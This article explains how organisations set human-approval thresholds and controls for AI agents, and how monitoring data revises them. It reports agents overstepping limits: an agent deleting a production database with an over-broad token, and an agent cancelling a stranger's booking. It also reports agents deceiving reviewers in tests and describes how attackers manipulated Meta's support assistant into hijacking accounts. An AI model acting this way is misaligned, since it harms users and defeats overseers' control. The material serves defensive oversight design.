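# Human approval thresholds for AI agents, and how monitoring data revises them

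## What an AI agent does and where a person can approve it

An AI *agent* is an AI model that carries out a task over several steps by calling tools, such as a shell, a database or a payment service. An agent can delete a file or send money itself, whereas a chatbot returns text and a person decides what to do with it. An *action* is one tool call that an agent proposes or makes, including details such as which file to delete, or how much money to send and to whom. An organisation that connects an agent to its systems must decide which actions run immediately, which wait for a person's approval and which its software refuses. The *approval threshold* is the level of risk at which an action must wait for approval.

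Purchasing departments have long used a similar rule, requiring a second signature above a certain sum. The rule is harder to apply to agents because they can propose actions far faster than people can read them. But software can record every proposal and every answer, so the organisation can more easily correct the threshold.

### The agent's cycle

Take a company whose agent answers customers who write in about their orders. The agent can:

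- read an order
- draft a reply
- send the reply
- issue a refund
- change the bank account into which the company pays a customer.

Reading an order changes nothing, and a bad draft takes a moment to delete. A sent email can't be taken back. A wrong refund loses the company a known sum, some of which it may recover. Changing a payout account takes only one small call, but if the new account is wrong, every later payment goes to the wrong person until someone notices.

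Suppose a customer writes that a lamp arrived broken. The software around the model gives the model the message, the company's instructions and a description of the tools. The model generates a plan (look up the order, check that it qualifies, refund, reply) and then a tool call, in a fixed format, to read the order. The software runs the call and adds the result to the model's input. The model then generates the next call, a €40 refund, and the cycle repeats until the software sends the reply. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Kiran Prakash, 2026) describes this agentic loop as the common core of coding agents and personal assistants.

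The surrounding software is called the harness. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) reviews how developers build it. In its account, the model never calls the payment service directly. It produces text that proposes a refund, and the harness checks the proposal against the agent's permissions before issuing the refund. This makes approval possible, because the harness can hold a call for a second or for two days while a person reviews it. The harness can also cap the number of steps, the cost and the running time, so that a looping agent stops even if nobody is watching.

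### Where a person can step in

An employee can approve the plan before any work starts. This requires one decision for a whole task, but the employee makes it before the agent has gathered the facts. For example, someone who approves "refund the customer if the lamp was damaged" has not yet seen the refund amount.

When each action needs approval, a person sees the exact call before it runs. The harness sends them an *approval request*, a message showing the proposed action, and the agent waits for their decision. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, works this way by default. The wait can be long. Prakash gives the example of a stock-ordering agent that waits two days for a manager to approve a supplier's price.

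The employee can instead let the agent run, follow along, and interrupt when something looks wrong. This suits slow, visible work, but it doesn't help with an action that finishes before anyone has read it.

Reviewing an agent's action afterwards takes the least effort from people. This has no drawback when the agent drafts a reply, because somebody can still correct the draft. If the agent issues a refund, however, the reviewer finds any mistake only after the money has gone.

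Companies can combine these approaches. In one pattern that Zhou and colleagues describe, the agent runs alone until a predefined signal appears, such as sensitive data or an irreversible operation, and then stops so a person can decide. Passing a decision from an automatic check to a person is called *escalation*.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026), an analysis of millions of interactions with Anthropic's models, gives some evidence on when people choose to approve an agent's actions manually. New users of Claude Code, with fewer than 50 sessions, switched off manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, users did so in over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from about 5% of turns to about 9% (a turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops). Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving actions to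 monitoring them. That is plausible, but interruptions are weak evidence that users are watching for harm. The most common reason for interrupting, given in 32% of cases, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much.

Agents also stop on their own. Claude Code requested approval or confirmation in 11% of such stops, and more often offered a choice between approaches. Anthropic warns that these stops may not come at the right moments. A company therefore needs a threshold that the harness enforces whether or not the agent stops on its own.

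### Levels of autonomy

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, arrange these possibilities on a scale, according to the role that remains for the user. Applied to the customer-service agent, it looks like this:

| Level | Person's role | The customer-service agent at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | An employee handles the case and calls on the agent for a summary or a suggested sentence |
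| 2 | Collaborator | Employee and agent divide the case, and the employee can take over the agent's share at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent handles the case and asks for advice along the way; the employee steers by comment |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone and stops only at a blocker, such as a missing password or a refund that needs sign-off |
| 5 | Observer | The agent settles every case; the employee can read the activity log and switch the agent off |

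"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" argues that autonomy is a design decision, since the same model with the same tools can run at any of the paper's five levels. The paper also separates autonomy from agency, which is roughly what the agent's tools allow it to do. An agent that has only a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has high autonomy and little agency. An agent that has many tools but keeps stopping to ask a person has low autonomy and a lot of agency.

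Approval thresholds belong mostly to level 4. Feng and colleagues warn that users who have lost interest may approve actions without looking, and that a misaligned agent could exploit this by gradually leading them towards riskier approvals. It is also hard for an agent to tell reliably which actions are consequential. They consider the level best suited to work with many low-stakes decisions.

By that standard, level 4 suits drafting replies but not changing payout accounts. The same agent does both, so a single level for the whole agent is too coarse for setting thresholds. Zhou and colleagues treat autonomy as a setting that an organisation can adjust for each task and tool, which is more useful here. The agent can read orders at level 5 and issue refunds at level 4, while only employees change payout accounts.

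The scale is also awkward for customer service because Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request. A research assistant's user is also the natural person to approve its actions. In customer service, however, the user is the customer, whose approval of their own refund provides no check.

On 29 May 2026, attackers began taking over prominent Instagram accounts, including the Obama White House's, through Meta's AI support assistant. According to The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot*, they started a password reset and then asked the assistant to change the email address on the account. The assistant sent a confirmation code to the new address, followed by a reset link. The code proved only that the attackers could read email sent to the address they had supplied.

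### Long runs and irreversible actions

Asking a person to approve every action would have stopped those attacks only if the person had checked carefully, and agents now do so much work that careful checking takes a lot of time. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) measured the use of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other office work. On 11 June 2026, the median OpenAI employee had Codex running for 2.5 hours. Employees at the 99th percentile ran about 71 hours of agent work that day, which requires several agents at once, and 28.6% of staff ran five or more at the same time at some point that week. If five agents each propose one action a minute, a person who reviews every action has to make a decision every twelve seconds.

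OpenAI's staff are far from typical. About two thirds of users in outside organisations never ran two Codex agents at the same time that week. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports that fewer than 1% of consumers active on ChatGPT or Codex had used Codex in the previous four weeks. In Anthropic's data, the median Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds. The growth was in the longest turns, with the 99.9th percentile rising from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

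Some runs are now much longer than that. In October 2026 the advertising company S4 Capital said that coding agents at its Monks business work unsupervised for 36 to 48 hours (Digiday, *At S4 Capital's Monks, agents can run autonomously, unsupervised for days*). Staff write the requirements beforehand, and the agents test and review one another's code. People are also delegating larger tasks. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) used a model to estimate that 25.6% of sampled individual Codex users had delegated at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours. OpenAI calls this figure directional.

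People are less involved when agents work on more complex tasks. Anthropic found that, among customers who build on its models, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% on complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

Few of an agent's actions are irreversible. Anthropic used its own model to classify nearly a million sampled tool calls, and 0.8% of them, or about 8,000, were classed as irreversible. This average doesn't show how those calls are distributed across different kinds of work. Nearly half the sample came from software engineering, but Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is emailing a customer, which customer-service agents do routinely.

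A single call can also do more damage than months of ordinary errors. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, deleted the firm's production database and its backups with one call to its cloud provider, Railway. The deletion took nine seconds, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Some rental companies could not find records for customers who had arrived to collect a car.

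### What the agent can reach, when it must ask, what the log records

More than one control failed at PocketOS. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* reports that the agent was working in a staging environment, a separate copy for testing, when it had a credentials problem. It used an access token that was intended for a limited function but carried broad permissions across the company's infrastructure. Railway then deleted the production environment without a confirmation step. The agent's written instructions included safety rules, but no mechanism enforced them.

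Two separate things limit what an AI agent can reach: its sandbox and its scope. A *sandbox* is a technical boundary that limits which files, networks and systems are open to the agent. *Scope* is the set of systems, data and operations that the *agent identity* is permitted to use. The agent identity is the account or credential under which the agent acts, and it is tied to a responsible person or team. A tight sandbox with one opening to the payment service gives little protection if the agent's credential permits every operation in that service. Under the principle of *least privilege*, an identity should have only the permissions its task needs. For example, an agent that only answers questions about deliveries should not hold a credential that can change payout accounts.

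The missing confirmation step was a failure of the approval threshold. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the manual page for Codex, distinguishes the sandbox mode, which determines what Codex can technically do, from the approval policy, which determines when it must stop and ask. An administrator can set them independently. With approval requests turned off, Codex can only look at files if it has read-only access, but it can do nearly anything if it has full access. OpenAI advises against combining full access with no approval requests.

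The sandbox and the approval policy affect each other. In Codex's standard mode, actions inside the sandbox run without review, and Codex requests approval mainly when the agent tries to go beyond it. Widening the sandbox therefore reduces the number of requests, even if the approval policy stays the same. Codex also requests approval before any call to a connected app that is labeled "destructive", but this safeguard depends on the app's developer applying the label.

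Logs are the remaining control, though they don't block actions on their own. Codex can record each approval or denial, whether the user or the configuration made that decision, and what the tool returned. OpenAI doesn't export these records by default, so a company can use approval thresholds for months without a central record for evaluating them.

In its emergency repair, Meta cut the assistant's reach by disabling the flows that could change email addresses and reset passwords. The Decoder argues that these actions should always have required a fixed check, such as a confirmation sent to the original email address. Such a check needs no employee and does not depend on the model detecting a lie.

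### From policy to record and back

A *policy* is the set of written and machine-enforced rules that determine what an agent may do and when it must ask for approval. Zhou and colleagues describe policies that developers keep separate from the agent's code, in versions that an auditor can inspect. These policies include company-wide limits that individual projects cannot override. Policies usually sort actions into *risk tiers*, which are groups of actions handled the same way because they could cause similar harm.

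Suppose, with invented figures, that the customer-service policy lets refunds of up to €50 go through and holds larger ones for approval. If the agent proposes a refund of €70, an employee or a *reviewing model* decides whether to allow it. A reviewing model is a separate AI model that approves or blocks proposed actions in place of a person. If the refund is approved, the payment service makes it. The harness adds the proposal, the decision and the result to the *trace*, the linked record of everything the agent did in that task, in order.

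A month later, somebody reviews the traces and finds that employees approved all 600 requests for refunds between €50 and €80, most within seconds. The refunds may all have been sound, in which case the threshold is too low. Or the employees may have stopped reading the requests because of *approval fatigue*, the loss of attention that comes from answering many requests, nearly all of them harmless.

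To tell which it was, the company has to find out from complaints or an audit which refunds were wrong. The *detection rate* (*d*) is the share of harmful actions that a reviewer stops. The *false negative rate* is the share of harmful actions the reviewer lets through, or 1 − *d*, and the *false positive rate* is the share of harmless actions the reviewer wrongly blocks. Here the false positive rate is zero. If any of the 600 refunds was fraudulent, *d* for the batch is also zero, and if none was, the batch can't be used to estimate *d*.

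The company uses the findings to revise the policy, and the cycle starts again. It might raise the threshold to €80, or keep the threshold and remove an operation from the agent's scope because the traces show the agent never uses it. It might also add a *risk scenario*, a written account of one way the agent could cause harm, with its trigger, path, consequence and safeguard. The scenario for the payout account comes mostly from the Instagram thefts. A stranger writes in posing as the customer, the agent changes the account on request, and later payments go to the stranger. The safeguard is a confirmation sent to the contact details already on file before the change takes effect.

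## Sorting actions into those that run, wait or are refused

The risk scenario for the payout account covers one operation, but a policy has to cover every call the agent can generate, including calls nobody anticipated when writing the rules. Companies therefore sort actions by how much harm each could do and how likely that harm is, and they need a default for any action that doesn't fit a category.

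### What makes an action risky

Singapore's government has published detailed advice on this. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) is the work of the Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency. It released version 1.5 on 20 May 2026, after comments from more than 60 companies, and updated it on 5 June. IMDA treats risk as a function of impact and likelihood. Impact depends on:

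- how much error the field tolerates
- whether the agent can see sensitive data
- whether it can reach external systems
- whether it can change data or only read it, and how wide a range of actions it has
- how easily someone can reverse what it does.

The likelihood of harm rises with the agent's autonomy, the complexity of its task and its access to external systems. An agent that can send data out can leak it. An agent that reads material from outside, such as a customer-service agent that reads strangers' messages all day, is open to *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in a text in the hope that the model will follow them.

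Version 1.5 added two factors to the likelihood list. One is whether another company supplies or operates the agent, which limits what the organisation using it can see and control. The other is how complex the whole system is, for example when several agents hand work to one another. The new version also compares rules that software enforces with instructions in a prompt, and recommends tracking how often reviewers override an agent and how quickly they answer.

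IMDA gives no weights for these factors and applies them to a whole use case, although several of them differ from one action to the next:

| | Read an order | Send a reply | Refund €40 | Change a payout account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive data | Address, purchases | Whatever the reply contains | Payment record | Bank details |
| Read or write | Read | Write | Write | Write |
| Reversibility | Nothing to reverse | None | Partial | Full until the next payment, then poor |
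| External exposure | None | The text leaves the company | Money leaves the company | All later payments go to the new account |

Reversibility is the hardest row to fill in. HiveMQ's *Set Human Oversight*, a manual page for software that runs agents on industrial data, bases it on how long it takes to restore the previous state and whether anything outside the platform acts on the result before then. A payout change can look harmless because an employee can restore the old account number in seconds, but if the company pays customers on Fridays, a change made on Monday is reversible for only four days. The company can lengthen that period by delaying the first payment to any new account, which gives the real customer time to object.

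Autonomy and complexity hardly vary between the actions of a single agent, but they should shift all of its thresholds. If the software forces the agent through a fixed procedure (read the order, check the photograph, then propose a refund), the company can reasonably let larger refunds run without approval than if the model chooses its own steps.

### Four reasons to ask a person

IMDA recommends human approval at significant checkpoints and gives four kinds of trigger:

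- high stakes, such as editing sensitive data, making a final medical or legal decision, or doing anything that may create liability
- irreversible actions, such as permanent deletion, sending messages and making payments
- atypical behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median
- limits that users set for themselves, such as approval for any purchase above a certain sum.

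If the company applied the trigger for irreversible actions literally, it would hold every email and refund that the customer-service agent proposes. IMDA offers its triggers as examples of what a checkpoint can include, and elsewhere it describes agents that need approval only for payments above a predefined amount. The company therefore still has to decide which actions within each category need approval. It might let delivery updates go out without review and hold any reply that admits fault. The refund limit depends on how the cost of a reviewer's time compares with the expected loss.

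The trigger for atypical behaviour can catch cases that no specific rule covers. A €45 refund is ordinary, but the ninth in an hour to accounts opened that week is not. The trigger needs a baseline of normal behaviour, which a new agent doesn't have, so a company should start with tighter fixed limits. In customer service, user-defined limits should only add restrictions. A customer should be able to forbid any payout change by email, but not to waive the company's own checks.

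### From factors to tiers

An approval policy uses a list of factors to assign each action to a tier. IMDA includes a case from Dayos, an automation company whose agent handles its internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of tickets fell into the lowest tier, where the agent acts without an engineer and a reviewer audits a cross-section every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve. The agent does not touch the remaining 10%, which include changes to security and permissions.

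Dayos puts password resets in the lowest tier because it considers them fully reversible. The Instagram thefts began with a password reset, and what a thief does before the reset is reversed may be permanent. Dayos's agent serves colleagues rather than the public, which lowers the risk, but an impostor can pose as a colleague. In this tier, the person who filed the ticket also confirms the agent's proposal, so the confirmation doesn't protect against an impostor.

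Amazon Web Services (AWS) also recommends three tiers, in *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, but divides actions among them differently. Autonomous actions are low-risk and reversible, and simply run. Notify actions carry medium risk and also run, but an operator is notified. Approve actions are high-risk or irreversible and wait for explicit approval. An automatic filter, separate from the three tiers, refuses actions that violate policy before a reviewer sees them.

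The notify tier is the most likely to give a false sense of security. It suits actions whose harm develops slowly enough for someone to read the notice and step in. At PocketOS, deleting the database took nine seconds, so a notice would have alerted the firm sooner but not in time to prevent the loss.

### SAFR, a checkpoint before every action

On 3 July 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), which regulates the country's financial sector, published a paper that it had written with financial institutions and technology companies. Its subject is a framework called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime, or SAFR, which places a checkpoint between an agent's decision and the execution of that decision. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes four components:

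- Agent identity ties each proposed action to a registered agent, and this check comes before any other.
- The controls repository is the institution's rulebook, with rules drawn from law, internal policy, product terms and the user's own instructions.
- The disposition engine compares the action with the relevant rules and selects an outcome.
- The audit log records every decision in a form that nobody can alter unnoticed.

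The components share a single structured record, the "governance envelope", which sets out what the agent intends to do, why, and on what evidence.

The disposition engine has four possible outcomes: deny, escalate, auto-execute and observe. The name of the last is slightly misleading, because an observed action still goes ahead. Fintech News Singapore explains that the system lets it proceed and flags it for monitoring. That makes it close to Amazon's notify tier:

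| What happens to the action | AWS | Dayos | SAFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| It runs | Autonomous | Lowest tier, with audits every two weeks | Auto-execute |
| It runs and someone hears of it | Notify | No equivalent | Observe |
| It waits for a person | Approve | Middle tier | Escalate |
| The agent may not do it | Automatic filter, no tier | Top tier | Deny |

SAFR has less authority than the regulator's name on the paper suggests. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026), it is not regulatory guidance and does not set out supervisory expectations or anticipate future ones. A bank therefore can't treat adopting SAFR as proof of compliance. Fintech News Singapore calls it an industry reference model and lists example uses from firms including Mastercard, Visa, OCBC and Manulife.

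### A payout change, check by check

Suppose the company lets its agent prepare payout changes but not complete them alone. Someone posing as a customer writes in and asks for future payments to go to a new account. The model generates a call for this change. A *gateway*, software between the agent and the company's systems, receives the call and applies five checks.

**Identity.** The gateway looks up the agent's credential and confirms that it belongs to the registered customer-service agent and that the agent's scope includes payout changes. At a stricter company, the scope would exclude payout changes and the attempt would end here. The impostor's request passes because this check doesn't verify the customer.

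**Refusals.** *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) puts refusal rules ahead of all rules that grant permission, so that a broad rule allowing all calls to the payment service can't override a narrower refusal. The company here might refuse any payout change within 14 days of a change to the customer's email address. That would stop an attacker who had just replaced the address, but the impostor hasn't changed it, so the call passes this check too.

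**Allowed actions.** The list of actions that run immediately includes reading orders and issuing refunds of up to €50. It doesn't include payout changes, so the call goes on to the next check.

**Sandbox limits.** The sandbox would block the agent from uploading the customer database to a file-sharing site. But the agent needs the payment service for refunds, so the sandbox permits that connection and lets through both good and bad payout changes. This check is much more useful for coding agents, which mostly change local files. In customer service, nearly everything that matters happens in a system the agent is supposed to reach.

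**A request to a person.** Huang and Zhou's design sends a human any action that the rules neither refuse nor allow. IMDA is stricter, and suggests denying by default any action that no approval policy covers. Denial seems better for an agent that strangers can write to, because a reviewer can't easily judge an operation they have never seen before. An approval policy does cover the payout change, so the gateway holds the call and sends a person an approval request.

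AWS recommends that an approval request include the action, the agent's reasoning, an assessment of the impact and the history of the task. IMDA asks for short, clear requests without long logs or raw data. For a payout change, the most useful facts are the old and new accounts, how the customer proved their identity, and the date and size of the next payment. The agent's reasoning is the least useful here because it rests on the impostor's story. For high-risk actions, IMDA suggests also requiring the reviewer to write a justification before deciding, which makes them less likely to click without thinking.

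If the employee approves, the gateway must make sure that the approved call is the one that runs. According to PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can't Break*, finance departments do this by keeping approval outside the AI and tying it to the exact amount, recipient and account. If the agent then generates a call with a different account number, the earlier approval doesn't cover it.

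### Why the check sits outside the model

A company could instead write "never change a payout account without approval" in the agent's instructions. The model's output would then depend on both that sentence and the impostor's email. The model would usually follow the instruction, but a clever email can outweigh it, and the model may lose track of it in a long task. A gateway checks the operation's name and arguments against a rule, so the email's wording doesn't affect the result. IMDA therefore prefers system-level controls, such as blocking a tool rather than telling an agent not to use it, especially for higher-risk actions.

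The check also has to cover every route to the action. The SC Media commentary *The API was built for applications* describes a man in Melbourne who asked his AI assistant to move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent cancelled the place of the person ahead of him and could not restore it. The gym presumably did not intend members to cancel one another's bookings, but its server accepted the call without checking who was cancelling.

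SAFR can be installed in two ways. In native integration, the agent produces a governance record before each proposed action. In the gateway version, separate software intercepts the agent's outgoing calls. The gateway looks safer where a company doesn't fully trust the agent, because even actions the agent fails to declare have to pass through it.

Some platforms use the model's own confidence to help decide how strictly to check an action. In HiveMQ's software, an administrator can require, say, 95% confidence before an action runs on its own, and anything below that goes to a stricter setting. This may help when the model is uncertain, for example because a photograph of a lamp is blurred. It does little against deception, since an agent deceived by an impostor may still report high confidence.

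IMDA concedes that a model can do better than fixed rules where a risk is hard to define in advance, as with harmful content, and some companies use a reviewing model for such cases. That model should be separate from the agent whose actions it judges. SC Media's commentary also reports tests by Britain's AI Security Institute in which agents took 19 unauthorised actions across 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent wrote malicious code and invented online identities to persuade a human reviewer to approve it. Because agents may try to deceive reviewers, the facts in an approval request should come from the company's records wherever possible, not from the agent's description.

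### OpenAI's own rules for Codex

OpenAI (2026) published parts of its internal Codex configuration on 8 May, in *Running Codex safely at OpenAI*. The administrators' requirements permit two sandbox modes, one in which Codex can only read and one in which it can also write within a defined workspace. The requirements do not permit full access, and employees cannot override them.

Within those bounds, rules sort shell commands by how they begin. Each rule carries one of three decisions: allow, prompt or forbidden. The published rules let Codex list and view proposed code changes on GitHub, and inspect the servers that run OpenAI's software, without asking. According to OpenAI's manual, if several rules match a command, Codex applies the strictest. Huang and Zhou's order differs slightly because it has no rules that demand approval. A person decides only on actions that no rule covers, so an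 action on the allowed list always runs unless a refusal also covers it. In Codex, an administrator can allow a broad family of commands and still require approval for one of them.

In this rule format, "allow" lets a command run outside the sandbox without a prompt. It is also the default, so if an administrator forgets to state a decision in a rule, the commands it covers will run that way too.

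Sorting commands into reading and writing also fails to account for how sensitive the data is. One of the published rules allows any command that begins with "kubectl get", which retrieves information about a server cluster. The same command can retrieve stored passwords if the engineer's credentials permit it and no other rule stops it. Such a command changes nothing, but the sensitivity of the data would count against it on IMDA's list.

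Network access is sorted in a similar way. Codex can connect to expected destinations such as Microsoft's login page, needs approval for unfamiliar domains, and can't connect to Pastebin, a site where anyone can post text. Wildcard rules need care because, according to the OpenAI manual, "\*.example.com" covers subdomains such as api.example.com but not example.com itself, and a lone asterisk allows every public site that no other rule denies.

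Employees can approve a request once or approve that type of action for the session. OpenAI has a reviewing model approve low-risk requests to cross the sandbox boundary. Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy, which appears in IMDA's case studies, lets some approvals last longer. Permission to edit files expires with the session, but permission to run a shell command can be permanent for a project or a command. A permanent approval is in effect a new allow rule, which a single engineer can create in haste.

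### Who answers, and what happens when nobody does

An approval request should go to someone who understands the action and did not request it. A large refund might go to the customer-service supervisor, while a payout change should go to someone in the payments team, who knows what account fraud looks like. PYMNTS describes an emerging rule in finance that no one should be able to request, approve and execute the same movement of money.

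Companies can write down in advance who handles each escalation. *Template: Escalation Decision Matrix*, a published form, assigns each trigger a recipient and a deadline. When an agent attempts a prohibited action, the system blocks it and alerts the compliance and security staff on call, who have 15 minutes to respond. A low-confidence recommendation goes to an assigned reviewer, who has four hours. The deadlines are only illustrative, but a 15-minute deadline requires a company to have someone on duty at night.

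When people miss a request, the software's timeout setting determines what happens. AWS recommends passing the request to a second reviewer or falling back on a safe default. In the sample code for expense claims in Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, the system sends a reminder after four hours, escalates to a manager after 24, and stops with an error if nobody has approved within seven days. A smaller problem is that circumstances can change during a long wait. For example, another employee may already have refunded the order by the time an approval arrives, so the gateway should run its checks again before it executes the call.

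HiveMQ documents the opposite default, under which its agents run every action without approval unless an administrator configures otherwise. An administrator who wants approvals can put actions in a "supervised" or a "controlled" lane, and can choose whether an unanswered action continues, is skipped or is cancelled. If nobody changes the timeout settings, the agent waits five minutes and then proceeds "as if a person approved it". With those settings, an impostor's 2:00 a.m. request to change a payout account would go through at 2:05 if nobody answered it.

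HiveMQ describes controlled actions as ones that run only after explicit approval. Yet its timeout rules give both lanes the same fallback, so administrators should follow its advice to set unanswered controlled actions to "reject" rather than rely on the lane's name. HiveMQ offers "continue" because a factory agent may run all night with nobody on shift, and stalling over a routine adjustment has drawbacks. It advises using this option only for actions where running without approval is acceptable.

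IMDA recommends denying actions when supervisors are unreachable, which is nearly always right for a customer-service agent but isn't safe everywhere. In one of HiveMQ's examples, an agent asks to stop a production line after a critical quality failure. If nobody answers within ten minutes, the software rejects the request and the line keeps running. For each action, a company should ask whether doing nothing is safer. A request to change a payout account should lapse if nobody answers, but a request to freeze payments to a suspicious account should probably go through.

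### Permitted actions that add up to a forbidden one

The gateway described so far checks each call separately. Huang and Zhou point out that actions can be "individually safe but collectively dangerous". If only refunds above €50 need approval, someone who persuades the agent to refund €500 in ten payments of €50 never triggers an approval request.

The remedy is to limit totals as well as single actions. Suppose, with invented figures, that the company allows refunds of up to *L* = €50 each, *C* = €100 per customer per month, and *G* = €2,000 per day for all customers together. If an attacker controls *m* customer accounts and obtains *n* refunds in a day, the most the company can lose that day without a person's approval is

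min(*nL*, *mC*, *G*).

At one refund a minute, *nL* comes to €72,000 a day. With 300 fake accounts, the limit per customer reduces that to €30,000, and the daily limit reduces it to €2,000. The daily limit also affects honest customers. If a whole batch of lamps arrives broken, genuine refunds could reach €2,000 by noon. Refunds beyond the daily limit should wait for a person's approval instead of failing. The payment service should track the total, because ten agents that each track their own could pay out ten times the limit.

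Huang and Zhou place such budget caps last in a series of nested limits, after the sandbox, file and network restrictions, and caps on call rates. Each layer limits the damage when the ones inside it fail.

Totals don't help when the danger comes from the order of actions. Changing a customer's email address, sending a confirmation code to the address on file and changing the payout account might each be acceptable alone, but in that order they amount to an account takeover. The 14-day refusal rule addresses this by making one permission depend on earlier actions. Finance departments have long dealt with a similar problem by separating duties. PYMNTS warns that a single agent able to create vendors, approve invoices and release payments undoes that separation. Splitting the work between agents with different permissions restores some of it, as long as one agent can't instruct the next.

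Access to data can also create a risk when combined with other permissions. An agent allowed to read bank details and send email could leak those details. IMDA recommends taint tracing, in which designers map every path that untrusted data can take through a system. Here, the map would show that a stranger's message can reach the model that reads bank details and writes emails. The company could then remove bank details from what the agent can see, or hold any email that contains an account number.

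A single shell command can combine a permitted step with a forbidden one. In IMDA's account of CodeBuddy, a developer has approved a command that fetches documentation from a website. A later command starts the same way but then writes an unexpected file. CodeBuddy can require the developer to approve this longer command separately.

Asking a person to approve a whole plan can also expose a bad combination of actions. An employee who sees the email change, the code and the payout change together is more likely to recognise a takeover than three employees who each see one step. IMDA suggests letting the reviewer edit the plan before the agent starts, which is often more productive than only approving or rejecting it.

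A good plan can still go wrong in execution. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) calls this the goal-plan-execution gap. An agent can misread what the user wants when it makes the plan, and then lose context or misuse a tool while carrying it out. The employee who approved the plan would see none of the later errors. The company can narrow the gap by turning the plan into limits that the gateway enforces, such as a single refund of at most €40 for this order. Any call outside those limits needs a new approval. For a short customer-service case, this may take the employee as long as approving the refund itself, so it makes more sense for long or repeated tasks.

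Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in IMDA's case studies, does something similar for its monthly payroll. Before each run, the head of human resources issues the agent an authorisation that specifies which employee records it may use, the caps on expense claims and a ceiling on the total bank transfer. The ceiling is the sum of base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware checks every action against these limits and blocks anything outside them. A ceiling on the total would not reveal that one salary was going to a stranger's account, so the process also cross-checks account details before sending the money.

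## Calculating when asking a person is worthwhile

The €50 refund limit in the customer-service policy is invented, but a company can calculate its own. An approval request takes a reviewer's time and keeps the customer waiting. It is worth sending if, on average, it prevents more loss than the review and delay cause.

### The basic rule

The calculation uses six quantities:

- *p*, the chance that the action is harmful
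- *L*, the loss if a harmful action runs
- *d*, the reviewer's detection rate
- *c*, the cost of one review, including the delay
- *f*, the chance that the reviewer wrongly stops a harmless action
- *b*, the cost of stopping a harmless action.

If the action runs without review, the expected loss is *pL*. With a review it falls to *p*(1 − *d*)*L*, because the reviewer misses some harmful actions. But the company also pays *c*, and with probability (1 − *p*)*f* it pays *b* for a harmless action that the reviewer stopped. Asking therefore pays when

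*p·d·L* > *c* + (1 − *p*)·*f*·*b*.

If reviewers almost never stop harmless actions, *f* is close to zero, and asking pays when *p* is above

*p*\* = *c*/(*dL*).

The company can use this calculation to check its refund limit. Suppose a review costs €2, the reviewer stops 90% of wrong refunds, and the company never recovers a wrong refund. Reviewing a €50 refund saves money if more than about 4.4% of refunds that size are wrong, since 2/(0.9 × 50) is about 0.044. If only 1% are wrong, the company should let refunds of up to about €220 run without approval.

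### A good reviewer, a weak reviewer and a refusal

Suppose reviewing a payout-account change costs $2, a fraudulent change costs $10,000, and the reviewer stops 90% of fraudulent changes. The threshold *p*\* is then 2/9,000, or about 0.022%, so asking a person is worthwhile if more than one change in 4,500 is fraudulent. If reviewers also wrongly stopped one genuine change in five, at a cost of $5 each, the threshold would rise to about 0.033%.

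Some reviewers detect far less. At *d* = 0.136, *p*\* is 2/1,360, about 0.147%, or one change in 680. Fewer requests are worth sending to this reviewer because each $2 review prevents less loss, even though the changes are just as dangerous.

Suppose one change in 1,000 is fraudulent, so each change carries an expected loss of $10. The good reviewer prevents $9 of that loss for $2, and the weak reviewer prevents $1.36 for the same price. Asking the weak reviewer costs more than it saves, but letting the change run without review still loses $10 on average.

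The company could get a better reviewer. Raising *d* from 0.136 to 0.9 is worth $7.64 per request, which may cover a short phone call to the number on file. Or it could have the agent refuse all payout changes and send customers to the website, where they have to log in. If a refusal costs $5 in inconvenience and support when the customer is genuine, and *f* is zero, the options compare as follows:

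| Choice | Expected cost per payout change |
|---|---|
| Let it run | $10.00 |
| Ask the good reviewer | $3.00 |
| Ask the weak reviewer | $10.64 |
| Refuse | $5.00 |

With the good reviewer, the company should let changes run when *p* is below 0.022%, ask for approval when it is between 0.022% and about 0.3%, and refuse changes above that. With the weak reviewer, asking is never the cheapest choice, so the company should let changes run when *p* is below about 0.05% and refuse them above that.

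*CATWAY* (2026) sets up the same three-way choice for robots that receive spoken or written commands. Its cost of asking also includes any loss that remains after the answer, like the *p*(1 − *d*)*L* term here. With the paper's example costs and a command that is either clear or unsafe, executing is better than asking only when "clear" is more than 18 times as likely as "unsafe".

### When extra requests make the reviewer worse

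So far *d* has been a fixed number, but approval fatigue can lower it as requests multiply. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an agent proposes two kinds of action each day:

- 10 risky actions, each with a 1% chance of a $10,000 loss
- 200 minor actions, each with a 0.01% chance of a $1,000 loss.

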